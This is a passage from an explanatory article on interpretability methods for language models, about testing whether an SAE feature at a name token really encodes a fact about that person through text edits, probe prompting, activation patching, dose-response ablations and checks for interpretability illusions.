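Even a perfect trace shows only the route by which information arrived. For example, DFA could trace a "Paris" feature at the last "Bob" to the word "Paris" in both "Alice lives in Paris. Bob" and "Bob lives in Paris. Today Bob", even though Bob is described as living in Paris only in the second text.

Knowing why the head attends to a position is better evidence. In the second text, a head might attend from "Bob" to "Paris" because information about Bob at the city's token matches the query. But if the attention score comes from a general tendency to attend to place names, the copied city is probably just context. QK attributions could distinguish these cases if the SAE had features for the binding information. If it doesn't, as Wattenberg and Viégas feared, the part of the score that distinguishes them will be among the error terms.

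*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes a way to find that part without an SAE. The researchers compare a query $q$ with a key $k^+$ that matches it in one respect, such as order, and with a key $k^-$ that doesn't. They average over many examples and subtract:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big]$$

Whatever the two kinds of pair have in common cancels out, and the largest remaining directions show where the head compares that property.

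In nine attention heads of a Llama model answering questions about which box holds an object, order usually took up two or three directions in the keys, and the identity of the queried object took up nine or ten. Swapping both parts between the keys of the correct box and another box moved most of the attention to the other box. Swapping only one part moved less attention, and swapping random directions had almost no effect.

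Researchers can also split each attention score into a part from order, a part from identity and a remainder. In one example, the order part favoured one wrong box and the identity part favoured another, errors that the final attention weights could hide. Researchers have to choose the property in advance and construct matching and non-matching examples, so the method cannot discover an unexpected kind of binding.

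The same split could help show whether a "Paris" feature at "Bob" concerns Bob. This would be more likely if order or identity accounted for most of the score between the two tokens. But in the binding experiments, the query always came from the last token of a question, where the model produces the answer. No one has yet tested whether the same directions matter when a head attends from a name in running text.

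## Testing a reading by changing the text or the activations

A trace shows how information reached a position in one text. It doesn't show what the feature would do if the text were different, or whether the model's answers depend on the feature. To find out, researchers change the text or the activation and run the model again. Each reading of a feature is then a hypothesis about what the change will do.

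### Four readings of one feature

Suppose a "France" feature is active with a strength of 6.0 at the last word of the constructed text "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Lyon. Bob". The feature could be about Bob or Alice, since both live in France. It could describe the text so far, which mentions only French cities. It could also be a prediction, for example of a French surname.

Three edits replace "Paris", "Lyon" or both with "Rome". A fourth must change the likely next token without changing where anyone lives, and causal masking means the edit must come earlier in the text. For example, "Alice Smith lives in Paris. Bob Smith lives in Lyon. Bob" makes "Smith" the likely next token.

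| If the feature is about | Alice to Rome | Bob to Rome | Both to Rome | Surname Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | high | low | low | high |
| Alice | low | high | low | high |
| the text | high or somewhat lower | high or somewhat lower | low | high |
| the next token | high | low | low | low |

Bob is less likely to have a French surname if he lives in Rome, so the prediction reading also implies a drop when we edit the text to move him there. Only the surname edit distinguishes it from the reading about Bob.

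Here are invented activations for six features, each of which starts at 6.0:

| Alice to Rome | Bob to Rome | Both to Rome | Surname Smith | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5.7 | about Bob |
| 0.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 5.8 | about Alice |
| 5.7 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 5.9 | about the text |
| 5.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | about the next token |
| 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 5.8 | mostly Bob, partly Alice or the text |
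| 5.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3.2 | Bob and the next token |

The last two rows are mixed. In the fifth row, moving Alice lowers the activation by 1.4, moving Bob lowers it by 4.5, and moving both lowers it by 5.9, the sum of the two separate effects. An attention head that copies from both cities and gives Bob's more weight would produce this pattern. In the sixth row, the feature seems to carry a fact about Bob that also helps to predict his surname.

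Even in the first row, a head that always attends to the latest place name would give the same numbers, because Lyon is both Bob's city and the most recent one. The text "Bob lives in Lyon. Alice lives in Rome. Bob" distinguishes these explanations, because a feature about Bob should stay high at the final "Bob". The surname edit has a similar flaw, since an English surname also makes the text seem less French. Replacing "Lyon" with "Marseille" is a useful control. Bob still lives in France, so if the activation collapses, the label "France" is too broad.

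Gur-Arieh and colleagues built their texts about Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim on the same principle, but one confound remained. A vector copied from a text whose answer was "pie" might carry either a pointer to "pie" or the answer itself. They needed another experiment to tell these apart. When the vector is copied into a text that doesn't mention pie, the model should still answer "pie" if the vector carries the answer itself, but not if it carries a pointer.

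### Probe prompting

Writing such edits by hand for every feature in an attribution graph would take too long. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) automates part of the work for Gemma-2-2B. A language model identifies the concepts in a prompt and writes four or five probes that keep the sentence structure but vary the content. The method records where each feature peaks in every probe, then uses fixed rules to assign the feature a role.

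A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes counts as a detector for that word. One that peaks on several related words counts as a concept, and one with diffuse activity counts as a relationship. If a feature from layer 7 or later peaks on function words such as "is" and "the", it takes its name from a nearby content word, as in Say "Austin".

For example, in the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a layer 20 feature is weakly active (3.6) at the final "is". It could pass for a detector of that word, and the original prompt alone could not rule that out. In the probes, the feature is active at "is", "the" and "as", and reaches about 63 at a "the" right before "capital". At all these positions "capital" is about to follow, so the feature represents a prediction of that word.

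Birardi and Paulo then tested the labels in 44,596 interventions. They suppressed the features for one entity, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. As a control, they repeated this with the same number of random features from the same layers.

| Task | Pairs | Labeled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
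| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a work's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These figures are generous because a pair counts as a success if any of several combinations of features and strengths works. The random features were scored the same way, so the generous scoring does not explain the gap. In the task about states, choosing the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of their labels, worked for only 4.2% of pairs.

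In three of the four tasks, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labeled ones did, without redirecting the model to the target. An answer is easy to damage, so if removing the "France" feature at "Bob" stops the model from outputting "France", that is weak evidence about the feature. Exchanging features would provide far stronger evidence if it made the model output "Italy" for Bob and still output "France" for Alice.

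Probe prompting doesn't yet test for ownership, because each of its prompts follows a single chain such as Dallas, Texas and Austin. Birardi and Paulo suggest adding near-miss probes, which differ from the original in one concept the model might confuse. The edits in the hypothesis table are probes of this kind. Adding them would take a modest amount of time, since building and labeling the graph for one entity takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single small GPU, compared with about two hours for an experienced person to read a graph by hand.

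### Coffee and coffins

Small edits can also expose a bad label. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, using a public set of SAEs with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

Some features matched their labels. One in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", became more active as sentences got closer to that topic, and it also responded to coffee in German and Japanese. With the feature amplified, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

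Other labels failed simple tests. A feature labeled as being about wine and coffee was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active in "cup of poison", so it seems to respond to the phrase "cup of" rather than the drink. Another feature, in layer 29, was labeled "references to coffee" but was also active on "coffin". Suppressing it in a sentence about a funeral made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin", so both results suggest that the feature is tied to the letters "coff".

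A third feature, for coffee's origins and cultural significance, was active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". The word is the same in both phrases, so the difference must come from the context. On the bound reading, the feature would describe Africa, but it reflects the coffee mentioned two words earlier.

Ronge and colleagues also compared five coffee features within layer 18. For each feature's label, they chose ten phrases that should fit it best, such as "WiFi" and "Coffeehouse playlist" for café culture. The feature with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five sets, so the fine distinctions between the labels were mostly unreliable.

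Steering was erratic as well. Amplifying a tennis feature by a coefficient of 1 changed the favorite sport in the model's output from baseball to soccer, and a coefficient of 2 changed it to tennis. A feature for coffee and health produced coffee at 5 and tea at 6, and the grammar began to break down at 8. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such failures are. Each is also a single sampled continuation, and a slight disturbance can change which word the model samples. Comparing the probabilities of "tennis" and "soccer" at each strength would be more informative.

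### Changing a feature at one position

Editing the text shows what a feature depends on. To find out whether the model uses the feature, researchers have to change the activation, and only at the position in question.

For the "France" feature, the text could continue: "Bob is a friend of Alice. The country where Bob lives is". A second version asks about Alice in the last sentence. Everything up to the third "Bob" is the same in both, so causal masking guarantees the same activations there. The researcher then exchanges "France" for "Italy" in that one vector:

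$$h' = h - f_F\, d_F + g\, d_I$$

Here $f_F$ is the France feature's activation, $d_F$ and $d_I$ are the two features' directions, and $g$ is the Italy feature's usual activation at the name of someone who lives in Italy. The rest of the vector, including the SAE's reconstruction error, does not change.

The scores in the next table are invented. Each is the logit of "France" minus the logit of "Italy" at the end of a question. Without the exchange, the scores are 5.0 for Bob and 5.2 for Alice.

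| Score for Bob | Score for Alice | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 5.0 | the feature is about Bob |
| 4.9 | −0.6 | the feature is about Alice |
| 2.1 | 2.3 | a general push towards Italy |
| 4.9 | 5.1 | the answers don't depend on the feature here |

It matters that there are words between the change and the answer, because if the researcher added the Italy feature at the last token, the feature could promote "Italy" directly, whoever the question was about.

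The fourth result would be ambiguous, because the model could still read Bob's city from "Lyon" even if the feature at "Bob" concerned him.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, ran a systematic test of this kind on GPT-2 Small. They used the same kind of sentence about John and Mary as Kissane and colleagues. Three properties matter for the answer: who gives, who receives, and which of them the sentence mentions first. For each part of the model, they wrote the activation on prompt $p$ as

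$$a(p) \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{receiver}} + u_{\text{giver}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

They estimated each vector by averaging over prompts that share a property, such as Mary as the receiver, and subtracting the overall average $\bar{a}$. This gave them a dictionary with known meanings. They then measured how well SAE features could change one property without changing the others. Some SAEs did about as well as the known dictionary. But these SAEs were trained on sentences from the task itself, whereas interpreters usually use SAEs trained on ordinary text.

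### When other parts of the model compensate

A feature can matter even if removing it changes little. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another layer's effect increased to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads on ordinary text, although the compensation was imperfect and noisy.

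The latest explanation is that nothing switches on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers paired every statement with one of the opposite truth value and moved these core neurons gradually between the two activations, $a$ and $a'$:

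$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2}(a' - a)$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, at $\lambda = -1$ it has the other statement's value, and at 0 it is halfway. They then measured how much each of a set of later units contributed to the right answer at each dose $\lambda$, and found that it roughly followed a line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Suppose a neuron has an own contribution of 1 and a slope $\gamma$ of −3. It contributes −2 in the normal run, against the right answer, then 1 at the halfway point and 4 at full reversal. Someone who compared only the normal run with an ablation would think the neuron had started compensating for the ablation, but its contribution follows the same line throughout.

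Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights like the neuron in the example. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at the doses in between with a median error of 9% of each unit's range, but the response levels off beyond $\lambda = -1$. The units were chosen because their weights point to words for true and false, so the proportions don't apply to models in general.

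This is a reason to test the "France" feature at several strengths between its normal activation and the exchange, because setting it to zero tests only one arbitrary point on the scale. A small but steady trend in the answers about Bob would be better evidence than a single ablation. Counterweights can shrink the effect, so its size is not a good measure of the feature's importance.

### Effects that the model would not produce itself

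An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), the same three researchers give a network with three hidden units as an example. It turns an input $x$ into $(x, 0, x)$ and then computes

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

so the output is always equal to the input. The first unit varies but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third does any work.

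If we run the network on 1 and copy in the activation from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units, the hidden vector changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly what the network outputs for 5, although the third unit, which normally carries the input, hasn't changed. The patch works because the variation in the first unit has activated the second, which the network never uses in a normal run.

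A search of an MLP in GPT-2 Small for the direction that best shifts the model between two names led to a similar result. Patching that direction removed 46.7% of the preference for the right name, but patching the whole MLP slightly increased that preference. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output reduced the effect to 13.5%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this last check also rejects good directions. In the toy network, the third unit's direction is clearly right, but removing its ineffective part in the same way takes away 80% of its effect. They add that the MLP patch changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, too few to count as finding anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point. They argued that several parts of the model contribute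 to the choice, so one part that shifts the preference by half is significant even if it rarely changes the choice alone.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a way to check an effect without settling what counts as an illusion. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the vectors from two runs, and $w$ the direction in which the answer changes fastest. For small changes, patching along a unit direction $d$ has the effect

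$$e(d) = (d \cdot w)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

These effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of patching the whole vector, when summed over a full set of perpendicular directions. So one direction can have a larger effect than the whole vector only if the effects of the others sum to a negative number. With $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, patching the whole vector has an effect of 1, but patching the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and patching the direction perpendicular to that halfway direction has an effect of −0.207. With $w = (0, 1)$, patching the whole vector has no effect, but patching the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5.

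This matters most for directions that an algorithm chose for their effect. In one small Qwen model, a direction trained to change the verdict on a movie review moved the answer three times as far as the whole vector did. Across tasks and models, most of the excess disappeared when the direction was trained to match the whole vector's effect instead of producing the largest possible one. An SAE learns its directions by reconstruction, so its training does not select for large effects in this way. But an interpreter who tries fifty features at ten strengths and reports the most impressive result makes much the same selection.

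The check takes little work. The researcher replaces the whole vector at "Bob" with one from a text where Bob lives in Rome. If the answer about Bob stays the same after this replacement but changes when the researcher swaps a single feature, the feature swap has made the model do something it would not normally do at that position.

### Outside the normal range

Changing an activation along even a well-chosen direction can produce a vector that never occurs in ordinary use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. If natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$, two of them can lie at $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ from its center. Taking the nonzero coordinate from each gives $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the center and outside the disc.

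Grant and colleagues compared altered activation vectors with natural ones for three common methods, including SAE reconstructions and a replication of Feng and Steinhardt's work on binding. In each case, the altered vectors differed from the natural ones by more than the natural ones differed from each other. The researchers stress that this need not invalidate the results. The difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate hidden pathways that produce the expected answer through a different mechanism.

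A common safeguard is to repeat the intervention with a random direction of the same length. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) does this, as did Feng and Steinhardt when they swapped binding tags. If the random direction has little effect, disruption alone doesn't explain the result. But a random direction is a weak control for a hidden pathway because it is unlikely to affect one.

Another safeguard is to measure how unusual the altered vectors are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that interventions on a Gemma 3 model left vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and 0.91 to 1.10 times their length. The lengths are within the natural range, but 95% of natural pairs at those positions had a similarity of at least 0.997, so a vector with a similarity above 0.99 could still be unusual. There is stronger evidence that unusual vectors did not cause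 the effect. The interventions shifted the vectors by about the same amount at every position tested, but affected the model's stated confidence at only one.

The path between two natural activations can also matter. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), steering in a straight line produced predictions that fitted none of the target distributions, while steering along the curve of natural activations kept predictions much closer to them. When testing the "France" feature, it is therefore safer to set the Italy feature to a strength it has in a real text than to multiply that strength by 10 or 20 until the answer changes.

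### The order of checks

It makes sense to start with the easy checks, since they can rule out a wrong reading before anyone trains another SAE or edits an activation. Each row of the table assumes that the feature has passed the checks above it.

| Check | Cost | Wording it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Read the feature list | one run | "A France feature is active here." |
| Compare neighboring tokens and the tokens the feature promotes | almost nothing more | "The feature is specific to this name and doesn't seem to predict the next word." |
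| Edit the cities, their order and the likely next word | a few dozen runs | "The feature's activation at 'Bob' depends on where the text says Bob lives." |
| Trace the feature with DFA and QK attribution | suitable SAEs and some work by hand | "Attention brought this information from 'Lyon' because that is Bob's city." |
| Exchange the feature at "Bob" and ask about both people | tens of runs, with random directions and the whole vector for comparison | "The model uses this feature to answer questions about Bob, not Alice." |
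| Repeat with other names, cities, strengths and longer texts | hundreds of runs | "At this position, the model represents Bob as living in France." |

A researcher without SAEs for the attention layers can skip the trace and still run the last two checks, but has to guess which positions to change. If the exchange at "Bob" has no effect, the next positions to try are "Lyon" and the full stop after it.
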